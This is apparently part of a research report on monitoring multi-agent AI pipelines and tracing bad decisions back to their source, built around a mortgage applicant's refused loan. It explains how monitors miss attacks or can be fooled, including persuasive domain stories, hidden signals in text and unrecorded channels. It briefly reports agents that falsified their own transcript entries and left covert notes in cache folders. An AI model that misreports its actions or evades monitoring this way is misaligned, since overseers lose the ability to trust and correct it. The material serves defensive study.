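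PromptQL suggests storing hashes of prompts instead of the text, so that a company can delete personal data on request and still prove what the prompts contained. Short, predictable texts can be recovered from their hashes by guessing, although PromptQL describes hashes as irreversible. Someone with the hash of "Monthly income £2,000" could hash the same phrase with every whole-pound income up to £10,000 and find the match in a fraction of a second. Shah and Kathrotia recommend protecting identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret. They recommend keeping any text that reviewers need in an encrypted or restricted store.

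Storing only hashes would also defeat the purpose of the log, because hashes could show that the summary differed from the fraud agent's report, as any summary would, but not that "do not decide" had become "noted". The lender has to keep the full text for as long as someone might contest the decision. Once the lender deletes it, the hashes can verify a copy that Dana or the broker kept, but they can't recover the text if nobody kept one.

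## Tests of systems that monitor messages as they are sent

The lender can use a complete log to find out why it refused Dana, but only after refusing her. A live monitor could hold her file before the recommender reads a faulty summary. Researchers have built such monitors using fixed rules, patterns in who writes to whom, the numbers inside a language model, agents that check each other, and separate auditor models.

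Yang and colleagues propose five questions for judging a defence of this kind: which path to harm it is meant to block, what it can observe, what it can change and how early, what has to stay trustworthy for it to work, and what it can repair if the harm gets through. Most tests count how many attacks a monitor stops, so they largely do not answer the last two questions.

### Rules

A rule compares a message or action with a pattern written in advance. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses some rules that check only an agent's next action, such as running a command that contains certain words. Other rules also check earlier steps, and might match when an agent that has read sensitive data tries to send something outside the company. Rules need very little computation, and the same input always gives the same result.

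But rules miss whatever their writer did not anticipate. In a test on recorded runs of office agents, the rules skipped the decisive step in five harmful runs that an AI auditor reading every action had caught. The skipped steps were a software upgrade, a program call that wasn't on the keyword list, two mouse clicks that the record identified only by a number, and a final report.

The report is the closest of these to advice. Dana's lender could write a rule that blocks any summary that omits the words "do not decide" when the fraud report contains them, but the fraud agent might write "hold until confirmed" instead, which the rule would miss. A rule that recalculated her repayments as a share of £2,000 would detect no error.

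### Patterns in who writes to whom

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look at the whole network of agents. Their software converts messages into lists of numbers that represent what the messages mean, and builds a graph with the agents as points and the messages as links. A graph neural network, a model that combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. At the end of a round of discussion, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so the other agents don't receive their messages in the next round.

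G-Safeguard requires every message, its sender and its recipients, as well as training examples in which the attackers are already known. In one test, a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answered common-sense questions while some agents spread misinformation. The attack's success rate rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds without protection, but was 27.5% with G-Safeguard. Overall, G-Safeguard cut the success rate by 21 to 22 percentage points for instructions planted in agents' prompts, 16 for poisoned memories and 13 for attacks through tools. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o agents solving school mathematics problems (10.0% compared with 10.8%), because the attack rarely worked on them even without protection.

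Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, warn that detectors trained on known attackers may generalise poorly to other attacks. Such detectors could also miss mistakes by agents that aren't attackers, such as an income agent that misreads a payslip. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, follow the graph over time to detect false claims that models make up and amplify, as well as errors that someone injects. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a graph detector that explains its flags, which could help a loan officer decide whether to believe an alarm. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *TopoSHIELD*, estimate which agents and connections are most vulnerable and reshape the network accordingly.

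Timing is a bigger problem for Dana. Each agent in her pipeline writes once, so there is no next round. By the time G-Safeguard cut off the income agent, the recommender would already have used the income agent's figure. SAIGuard, which Yang and colleagues describe, suits a one-way pipeline better because it predicts what a message would change and can stop it before delivery.

### Scores from inside a model

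When a language model processes a token, components called attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that untrustworthy messages tended to receive larger weights than ordinary ones, and that different heads responded to different faults.

A-Trust, a method developed by He and colleagues, gives the message and its context to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. It measures how much weight each head gives to the message when processing the last token, then averages across the layers, leaving 32 numbers. From these numbers, six simple statistical models estimate the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks the message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. To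 train the statistical models, He and colleagues used examples that each had exactly one of these faults.

A-Trust needs a model's attention weights, which companies selling access to a model don't usually provide. But a separate open-weight model can do the scoring, so the lender's agents could run on any model.

A-Trust flagged between 77% and 90% of malicious messages across four kinds of attack. Asking GPT-4o to rate the messages, or measuring how improbable their wording was according to a language model, caught between 43% and 68%. A-Trust also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. That figure covers only questions the agents answered correctly, so the rate may be higher on harder work.

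Blocking flagged messages prevented only part of the damage. In one group of four agents answering physics questions, planted errors raised the share of wrong answers from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust reduced it to 49.1%. He and colleagues say the system lowers accuracy by less than two points when there is no attack, but their results show drops of up to 4.1 points.

Attention weights don't show what Dana earns. When the score for factual accuracy falls in an uncertain range, the system asks a Gemini model with access to Google Search, but the model can't find her payslips that way.

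The system also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But if a broker's agent inflated every second income it reported, only about half of its messages would be flagged, so the system would not remove it.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) raises a related objection to systems that summarise an agent's past behaviour in a single trust score. Such a score can't represent an agent that cooperates but is wrong, such as an honest income agent that can't read one employer's payslips. A-Trust's six scores partly avoid this problem if one of them detects the mistake.

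### Peers and auditor models

Agents can also check each other. Fan and Li proposed PeerGuard in 2025 to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Its agents inspect one another's reasoning in every round. The checking agents need to see their peers' messages, and they may miss an error if they run on the same model as their peers and share its mistakes.

A separate auditor model has no other job in the pipeline and can read messages from several agents together. Designs differ in what the auditor does. GuardAgent turns written safety requirements into executable checks, TrinityGuard assigns monitors to fixed places, and AuditAgent reviews each round.

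Wang and colleagues compared these methods with their own, BRA-Audit, on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents exchange messages to solve coordination problems, such as agreeing on one value or electing a leader. The researchers told a fifth of the agents to make the task fail. The table gives the average score, where 1 is perfect, and the average number of tokens per run, including those used by the agents themselves.

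| System | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no protection | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no protection | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Debate among agents | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit, PeerGuard and debate scored higher under attack than the unprotected system did when it wasn't attacked. The checks must also have corrected ordinary mistakes, so the scores don't measure how often each method detected attackers. GuardAgent probably did badly because a wrong vote or a failed election breaks no safety requirement. Wang and colleagues ran every method themselves and adapted AuditAgent from another system, so an independent comparison might produce a different ranking.

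Under attack, PeerGuard used 26,300 more tokens than the unprotected system, and BRA-Audit used 15,000 more. BRA-Audit therefore added about 43% fewer tokens than PeerGuard, although its total was only 17% lower.

### Where to spend a limited number of audits

BRA-Audit saves tokens by auditing only some messages. (An audit here is a live check by an auditor model.) It chooses which ones by estimating how much unchecked information each audit would keep from travelling further. The estimate uses three quantities:

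- **Audit gap** is the number of rounds since the agent that wrote the message was last audited. It is 1 for an agent audited in the previous round.
- **Downstream reach** is the number of later messages that depend on this one, plus one for the message itself.
- **Cumulative exposure** is the total amount of unchecked information that all the messages carry. Each message has a weight, its audit gap multiplied by its downstream reach. A message's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all earlier messages that reach it without passing through an audit. Cumulative exposure is the sum of these figures.

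Suppose four agents in a chain each write one message, all with audit gaps of 1. The first message affects all four, so its weight is 4, and the others have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Without an audit, the fourth message carries a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The table shows the effect of one audit.

| Audit placed at | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
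| Nowhere | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| Agent 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 30 |

An audit at the second agent is best because it covers two messages and protects two more. If nobody had audited the third agent for five rounds, its weight would be 10 instead of 2, and it would become the best place to audit, with a total of 29 compared with 32 for the second. When there are several audits to place, BRA-Audit picks the best place, recalculates and picks the next, because trying every combination would take too long.

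In Dana's pipeline, the three reports each have a weight of 3, the summary 2 and the recommendation 1, for a cumulative exposure of 32. Auditing at the summariser cuts this to 21, while auditing at any one of the reports cuts it only to 26. The larger reduction makes sense because an auditor at the summariser would read the three reports alongside the summary and could spot a warning the summary left out.

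The measure gives the income, credit and fraud reports the same weight, although one of the agents that write them may be wrong far more often than the others. It also assigns no value to auditing the last agent, because no other agent reads its message, even though the loan officer acts on it. To compensate, BRA-Audit always audits the agent that produces the final result.

On 150 logic questions, an attack cut accuracy from 92.0% to 39.3%. Auditing 40% of the candidate messages raised it to 82.0% when the researchers chose the messages at random and to 86.0% when BRA-Audit chose them. Random auditing therefore accounted for most of the recovery, and BRA-Audit's selection added the equivalent of six more correct answers. The difference was larger on open-ended research tasks, where BRA-Audit scored 0.902 and random selection scored 0.821.

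Auditing too little can also waste tokens. When BRA-Audit finds a problem, it blocks the affected messages and has the agents redo the work. On the logic questions, when it audited only 20% of candidates, the system used nearly four times as many tokens on redoing work as on auditing. When it audited every candidate, it used more tokens on auditing than on redoing work. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and the system used 11,300 tokens per question in total, compared with 8,200 when it audited 40% of candidates.

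### Rules that choose what an auditor reads

Zhang and colleagues save tokens in another way, by using rules to choose which actions an AI auditor examines. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sees the agent's recent messages, reasoning and actions, and can stop the chosen action before it happens. In their example, a security agent deceived by a phishing email has another agent add the sender to a list of trusted addresses. A rule selects this change, and the auditor traces it back to the email.

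The rules start out broad, selecting every action that changes something or sends information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same model that does the auditing, then revises the rules and the auditor's instructions after seeing which harmful runs they missed and which harmless ones they flagged. The system keeps a revision only if it raises

detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

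Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduces audit tokens by more than 80% and still catches every attack. That claim comes from two simulations, in which an attacker tried to obtain a secret key or have a database destroyed. Each simulation had only ten attack runs and ten harmless ones, and catching ten attacks out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Most of the saving came from the harmless runs, which contained hardly anything that resembled an attack. In those runs, the rules selected an action once in the first simulation and never in the second. At a lender, every application ends in a decision that deserves attention, so rules that select sensitive actions would do so much more often.

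The results on a public benchmark of office tasks are more informative. Auditing every action caught 81.5% of harmful runs and used 47,800 tokens per run. The two-stage method caught 72.8% and used 14,600 tokens per run, 69% fewer. It also cut false alarms from 11.8% of harmless runs to 5.9%. But on another set of runs, which the researchers used to check their tuning, the false-alarm rate was 24.2%, so a lender can't assume that 5.9% would hold for its own files.

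Some detections were accidental. Claude's safety filter sometimes refused to process a run because of its content, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. In one case the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", but accepted it once that word was removed. Of the 59 harmful runs that the two-stage method caught, 14 were caught only because of refusals. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a reasonable precaution, but a refusal doesn't show that the auditor identified what was wrong.

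### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor can have good detection and false-alarm rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a pipeline sends 10,000 messages, of which 10 are bad. The monitor flags 95% of the bad messages and 2% of the good ones:

real alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. With rates closer to A-Trust's, such as 85% detection and 8% false alarms, about 1 in 95 would be real.

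Benchmarks contain so many attacks that they don't show how often alarms would be false if attacks were rare. In the test of the two-stage auditor, 81 of 149 runs were harmful, and 59 of the auditor's 63 alarms were correct. If only one run in a thousand were harmful, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 1 alarm in 82 would be correct.

Developers also tend to tune monitors as if attacks were common. The formula for revising the two-stage auditor's rules gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection rate and a percentage point of false alarm rate. The formula that He and colleagues use to set A-Trust's thresholds does the same. But in the pipeline with 10 bad messages, one more point of detection rate catches an extra 0.1 of a bad message, while one more point of false alarm rate adds about 100 false alarms. A lender should set its thresholds using its own estimate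 of how often messages are bad.

False alarms also accumulate as a monitor checks more messages. If each application involved 50 messages and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 2% per message would flag 64% of sound applications at least once. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency when they ran BRA-Audit on the logic questions without an attack. It raised no false alarms when it audited 20% of the candidate messages, but it raised them on 4.7% of questions when it audited 40% of the messages and on 12% when it audited all of them.

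A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Sending the roughly 209 flagged messages to an independent monitor with the same error rates would leave about 9 real alarms and 4 false ones. But language models share many errors. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 100 false alarms would remain, and only 1 alarm in 12 would be real. Comparing the income report with the bank statements would be a better second check than asking another model to reread the report.

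### When a better reviewer makes things worse

Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Paradox* that using a more capable model as an auditor can make a system less secure. In their experiments, Worker agents examined requests and reported to a Manager agent, which decided whether to act. The attacks placed a harmful request inside a plausible story from a specialist field and contained no hidden commands.

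Across 42,000 trials, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the Workers became more capable, with a peak of 94.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the Workers' certainty. The stronger Workers were more likely to accept the story as legitimate and say so firmly, and the Managers took their confidence as a reason to go ahead.

The review of a loan application could fail in the same way. Suppose a broker's letter says, in correct banking terms, that Dana's other debts are being refinanced and should not be counted. A weak reviewer might not understand the letter and would report that something was unclear. A stronger one might understand it, find it plausible and write "the exclusion is standard practice", even though nobody had confirmed the refinancing.

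The explanation is plausible but not settled. It rests on a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. In the larger of two settings, with 14 Workers, certainty accounted for 74% of the effect. The result was in the same direction in the smaller setting, with six. But stronger Workers may also write more detailed reports or give better reasons, and the analysis can count the effect of those differences as an effect of certainty. Giving the Manager the same report in more and less certain wording would be a more direct test. Certainty also isn't always persuasive. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models followed wrong peers slightly less often when the peers sounded sure.

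Although the paper's title calls them auditors, the Workers resemble advisers, because the Manager treats their approval as a reason to act. The result applies less clearly when a monitor can only block messages and the receiver never learns that one has passed. It also concerns only one kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues ran BRA-Audit on GPT-5 instead of their usual Qwen model, BRA-Audit's AgentsNet score under attack rose from 0.821 to 0.855. A more capable model may be better at spotting corrupted results but easier to persuade with a sophisticated story. A lender that upgrades its auditor should therefore test the new model on misleading letters as well as on planted errors.

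Telling the Workers to be careful did not reliably help, but pairing Workers with different areas of competence cut attack success from 52.8% to 2.0% with almost no effect on ordinary tasks. This fits the earlier finding that a leading model and a small one seldom make the same mistakes. The remedy depends on keeping the two Workers different, so a company could undo it by upgrading both to the same model.

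### What monitors must trust and what they can repair

The table applies the five questions to four of these monitors.

| Monitor | Path it targets | What it observes | When it intervenes | What must be trustworthy | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Bad content spreading between agents | All messages and links | After each round | The match between real attacks and training examples | Nothing already read |
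| A-Trust | Untrustworthy messages | The message, its context and attention weights | Before delivery | The scoring model and its thresholds | Nothing already delivered |
| BRA-Audit | Errors passed along a chain of work | The work since the last audit | At chosen points during the run | The auditor model | Affected work within the run |
| Two-stage auditor | Harmful actions | The agent's recent record | Before the action | The rules, the auditor and the log | Nothing already done |

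None of the four systems covers every path by which information can reach an agent. If A-Trust blocks a message containing the false £2,000, the recommender could still find the figure in a shared file. Yang and colleagues point out that blocking one route doesn't protect a system when another leads to the same harm. A monitor of ordinary messages would also have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left in their package cache.

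The assumptions about trust can fail too. Zhang and colleagues sensibly store the log where agents have no access and assume that agents cannot alter it, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. A-Trust and the auditor models also rely on messages meaning what they appear to mean. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that training for other abilities can accidentally teach agents to hide signals in ordinary text, and that agents may work more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read. Companies could therefore weaken their monitors by making their agents more efficient.

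BRA-Audit goes furthest towards recovery, because it discards the affected work and has the agents redo it. But it can't withdraw a refusal letter that Dana has already received. Its tests also don't cover harm that outlasts a run, such as a mistaken fraud flag left in a shared file for a month. Yang and colleagues say that recovery requires finding everything derived from the original error, revoking any authority that came with it, repairing the stored information and checking that the repair worked. For the fraud flag, the lender would have to correct the file, find every application an agent checked against it, and determine which applicants it refused because of the flag.

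## Tests of tracing a bad decision back to its source

Before the lender can find everything an error affected, it has to know where the error started. Attribution means naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. Investigators of the July 2026 attack did similar work by matching messages with transcripts. Since 2025 researchers have tried to automate attribution, mostly by giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it which agent went wrong and when.

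### What counts as the decisive step

In Dana's log, the income agent reports a false figure of £2,000 at step 2, the summariser copies it at step 5, and the recommender refuses her a loan at step 6. Only the income agent made a mistake, but correcting the figure in either the income report or the summary would probably get her the loan. Testing which correction changes the outcome is therefore not enough to distinguish the agent that made the error from the one that copied it.

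Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, solve this by taking the earliest such step. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is

t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assume that the later steps are corrected too. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, let the agents carry on as normal. The difference matters when Dana has both a false income figure and a false fraud flag, and either is enough for a refusal. Under the 2025 definition, correcting the income report also corrects the later fraud report, so the income agent takes all the blame. If the fraud agent had reported first, it would take all the blame instead. Under the 2026 definition,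 no single correction gets Dana the loan, so the run has no decisive step.

### How people label the right answer

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. A program assembled most of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents, and average 50 steps.

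Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They also marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They discussed these until they all agreed, and then each checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

The experts struggled to agree because often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. In one run that Xia and colleagues describe, a user wanted to know how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. The recycling expert agent repeatedly failed to find the prices, and the validation expert agent then used an assumed price. The benchmark lists the validation agent as the one at fault. A reasonable person could instead blame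 the recycling agent, or the program that ended the run after the validation agent had asked for another look at Wikipedia.

The labels are therefore expert opinions about what a correction would have done. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such labels costly and often ambiguous, and proposes a method that learns from failed runs without them.

### Asking a model to read the log

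The simplest method is to give a model the question and the whole log, and ask which agent made the mistake, at which step, and why. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. In the other, it picks the half of the log it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it did not know the correct answer to the original question.

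| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On short runs, a random guess found the decisive step more often than any of the three methods. The benchmark's best-known results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages that include tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer. The 53.5% came from reading the whole log, which was the best method for finding agents, and the 14.2% came from reading one step at a time, which was the best for finding steps. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

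An approximate answer may still save an auditor time. When GPT-4o read the whole log of a long run, it came within five steps of the correct one 43.1% of the time. The methods were also better at finding patterns than at explaining single failures. All three correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that caused the most failures. A lender could use them to find out that its income agent needs attention, but they would be a poor basis for telling Dana why she was refused.

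Xia and colleagues improved on these figures with AgentLocate. A judge model names an agent and a step as the source of the bad decision. Three evaluators see its answer, and each gives its own answer and a confidence score. AgentLocate combines the evaluators' answers in a weighted vote and trains the judge on the whole exchange. Using Qwen2.5-7B, the trained judge found the right agent in 69.0% of short runs and the right step in 38.1%. On long runs, it scored 62.5% and 16.7% when it read the whole log, and 50.0% and 37.5% when it read one step at a time.

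These percentages imply a test set of only 42 short runs and 24 long ones. The 38.1% is 16 runs out of 42, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 53%. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. Even without special training, scores vary a lot with the model and the set-up. In a later test with Qwen2.5-72B, the three original methods found the right step in 25.5% to 33.7% of runs.

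AgentLocate most often went wrong by blaming agents that check or retrieve information late in a run. Xia and colleagues think this happens because earlier mistakes first become visible in their steps. In Dana's log, "30% of income" at step 6 looks more like a problem than "£2,000" at step 2. But these agents were also among the most common actual sources of error, so the judge may partly have learned to name whichever agent is usually at fault.

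A model that reads the log also tends to blame an agent even when none made a mistake. Xia and colleagues' prompt tells the judging model to pick an agent even if none made an obvious mistake. This is harmless in a benchmark that contains only failures, but if a lender used the same prompt to review a correct refusal, the model would blame an agent that had done nothing wrong.

Examining a model's internal activations has not yet solved the problem of finding which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these activations only weakly distinguish that step from the others, and it trains a second model to sharpen the difference.

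### Following the error backwards

An auditor can instead turn the log into a dependency graph. Each message, document or tool result is a point, with an arrow from it to whatever an agent produced from it. In Dana's case, the auditor starts at the refusal and follows the arrows back to the summary, then to the three reports, then to the bank statements and the credit file, comparing the items at the two ends of each arrow. The refusal, the summary and the income report all give £2,000, but the statements show £3,000, so the error entered at step 2. If the credit agent also used £2,000, the graph shows that it took the figure from the income report, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

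Tracing a bad decision to its source works only if the log records which sources each agent used, or if someone can infer them reliably. Benchmarks seldom provide this information. Of the 44 security benchmarks that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 examined full traces, and only one of those, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of dependencies or provenance. The others may record every message, but readers still have to work out which message led to which action.

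An arrow in the graph shows that the recommender had the income figure, but the figure may not have changed its decision. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the path that a graph suggests, by removing part of it or replaying the run.

Methods that use the structure of a run have made some progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how mistakes spread from step to step, and its method found the right step more often than the alternatives tested on both parts of Who&When. But it was less accurate at naming the agent on some of the longer runs, perhaps because it misses failures that spread differently from how it models them. For every method in the comparison, finding the step was much harder than finding the agent.

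### Replaying the run with one message changed

Replay applies the earlier replacement test to a whole run. The auditor keeps everything before step 2 as it was, replaces "£2,000" with "£3,000", and lets the later agents run again. The auditor can check whether the summariser added an error of its own by comparing the summariser's new page with the reports it received.

A single replay that ends in approval does not show that the change caused the approval, because the agents' outputs are partly random. The recommender in the earlier example approved Dana in 20 of 100 runs even with the false income report. So if the auditor changed only a harmless detail, such as the date format in the credit report, a replay would still end in approval 20% of the time. An auditor who changed four harmless messages, one at a time, and replayed each change once would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of seeing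 at least one approval and blaming the wrong message.

The remedy is to run both versions many times and compare the refusal rates. Twenty runs of each would usually be enough to detect the fall in refusals from 80% to 15% that the corrected income report produced. A good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would require nearly 300 runs of each, so replay is much better at confirming large influences than small ones.

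Changing one message can also change more than the auditor intended. Xia and colleagues warn that a single altered step often leads to different prompts, tool results and patterns of coordination later, which makes it hard to identify the decisive step consistently across replays. Dana's short, one-way pipeline limits this problem. In a long run with web searches, the replay might fail for a new reason.

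### Whether traces reveal known faults

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by causing the fault themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, so engineers introduce them deliberately and observe the effects.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that can delay, drop or shorten a message and record the effect in the trace. They tested only one-second delays, on 30 programming tasks with five runs per condition. In a simple pipeline of two agents, delaying the message between them lengthened the run by an average of 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system of software agents, the average was 59.2 seconds but the median was only 6.6 seconds. A few runs therefore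 account for most of the average, and some of those may have been slow for other reasons. The tool also marks each planted fault in the trace, so the experiment shows how a known fault can spread but doesn't test whether anyone could find an unknown one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran that blind test. They planted ten kinds of fault in five systems of agents, including slow tools, altered tool results, requests sent to the wrong agent, and safety checks that let through something they should have blocked. They then removed every marker that would reveal the fault. The resulting set had 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones. An automatic check confirmed that each fault had left the expected sign, although some signs showed only when compared with a normal run on the same input.

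The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten kinds. No model found the right location more than 31% of the time, or got both kind and location right more than 22% of the time. Seeing a normal run on the same input helped a lot with some faults, such as oversized responses. It did not help with bypassed safety checks, because the trace records a "pass" and the model has to know the policy to see that the pass was wrong.

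Part of the difficulty may be that the models received condensed traces. To make long traces manageable, the researchers shortened each entry, in one example from 13,802 characters to a single line of 245. A reader who sees only the start of a document can easily miss an altered figure further down. The faults were also technical, not bad advice. An altered tool result is the closest to Dana's case, since a bank-statement reader that returned £2,000 instead of £3,000 would leave no error message.

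### Certifying who was responsible

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records, a dependency graph and replay. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. Several parties hold a code that would expose any later change to the record. After a bad outcome, Audita works back through the listed messages and discards those whose intended effect never happened. It then searches for the smallest sets of messages that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, and reruns the case to confirm each set.

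Responsibility is a matter of degree in this system. A message in such a set gets the grade

1 / (messages changed + messages held fixed for the test)

If Dana's false income and false fraud flag were each enough to get her refused, Audita would have to change both to reverse the decision, so each would get a grade of ½. That fits the case better than a definition under which whichever agent reported first is to blame, or one under which no step is decisive.

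Audita also separates involvement from culpability. An agent is culpable only if it helped cause the outcome and its own messages violated a duty the operator had registered in advance. Audita's guarantees assume that the operator can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen prove that, under these assumptions, Audita never finds an agent culpable if its messages complied with its duties, even when other agents conspire against it. Forged entries can't change the verdict, but deleted entries make it less certain. When messages are missing, Audita reports whose they are instead of clearing the culprit.

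The protection against conspiracies matters because an agent can make an innocent colleague a cause of harm. Suppose the broker's agent pushes through bad loans only when the credit agent has filed a report. Removing the report would then prevent the bad loan, so the credit agent is involved. Du and Chen staged attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent was fully involved every time, but Audita never found it culpable and always identified the attacker.

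These guarantees don't ensure that Audita catches every harmful mistake. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. If the income agent followed its instructions and still misread a payslip, Audita could report it as involved but not culpable. A lender that wants to prevent the next mistake should therefore look at involvement first.

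Du and Chen tested Audita on failures in a group of agents solving school mathematics problems, and measured the gap between each method's grades and the true grades. The gap was 0.589 for a language model reading the log, 0.223 for the best alternative and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the correct answers. On more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents, modelled on public accident records, Audita made no errors. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents that had no culprit, while language models named a culprit every time, although the prompt allowed the answer "none".

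The comparison favours Audita because the "true" grades come from the same theory of causes and duties that it applies. In the mathematics tests, at least 95% of the failures had two responsible agents, largely because Du and Chen had given the agent that combined the answers a duty to combine them correctly. A method that names only one culprit could not match the "true" grades in those cases. Changing the registered duties while holding the facts fixed reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. The perfect score on accidents shows that the software applies its theory correctly, but not that courts or regulators would accept the theory.

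When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it still attributed none to an innocent agent. Notes in the names of cache folders, like those OpenAI's agents left, would be an unrecorded channel. Exact replay requires running one case at a time on an otherwise idle server, since handling several at once can change how the computer rounds numbers. If a supplier hosts the model, Audita has to use repeated runs instead and report a confidence interval. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly fewer than a language model that only read the log.

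### Correcting what the error reached

Attribution is complete once the auditor has followed the arrows back from the £2,000 to the income agent. For recovery, the auditor then follows the arrows forward from that agent to everything that came from it. Yang and colleagues list memories, documents, passwords, delegated powers and newly created agents among the places where the effects of a compromise can survive after its source has gone. They also find that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

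In Dana's case, the lender would have to correct the income report, the credit report that used its figure, the summary, and any customer profile or agent's memory that now gives her income as £2,000. Then it would have to reconsider her application. If it corrected only the refusal, an agent might find the old figure in memory when she next applied. The lender should log these corrections as new entries and keep the originals, because Dana may need them to show what went wrong.

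The same fault may have harmed other applicants. If the income agent overlooked Dana's second account, it may have done the same to every applicant with two accounts. A dependency graph of her application would not show these people, because their files never contained her figure. The lender therefore has to search for cases with the same features and check their incomes against the original statements.

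If the source was the broker's agent, the lender also has to cancel that agent's permissions and any it passed on to other agents. Otherwise, a subagent it had created might still be able to write to the shared files after the lender disconnects the broker's agent.

Some decisions made using mistaken information don't need to be redone. Suppose agents read a mistaken fraud flag while checking 400 applications, and the lender refused 60 of them. The flag may have made no difference to most of the 60. Rerunning each refusal 20 times with the flag and 20 times without it would take 2,400 runs and show which applicants were probably refused because of the flag. The lender should also check the approvals, since the flag may have led to smaller loans or worse terms.

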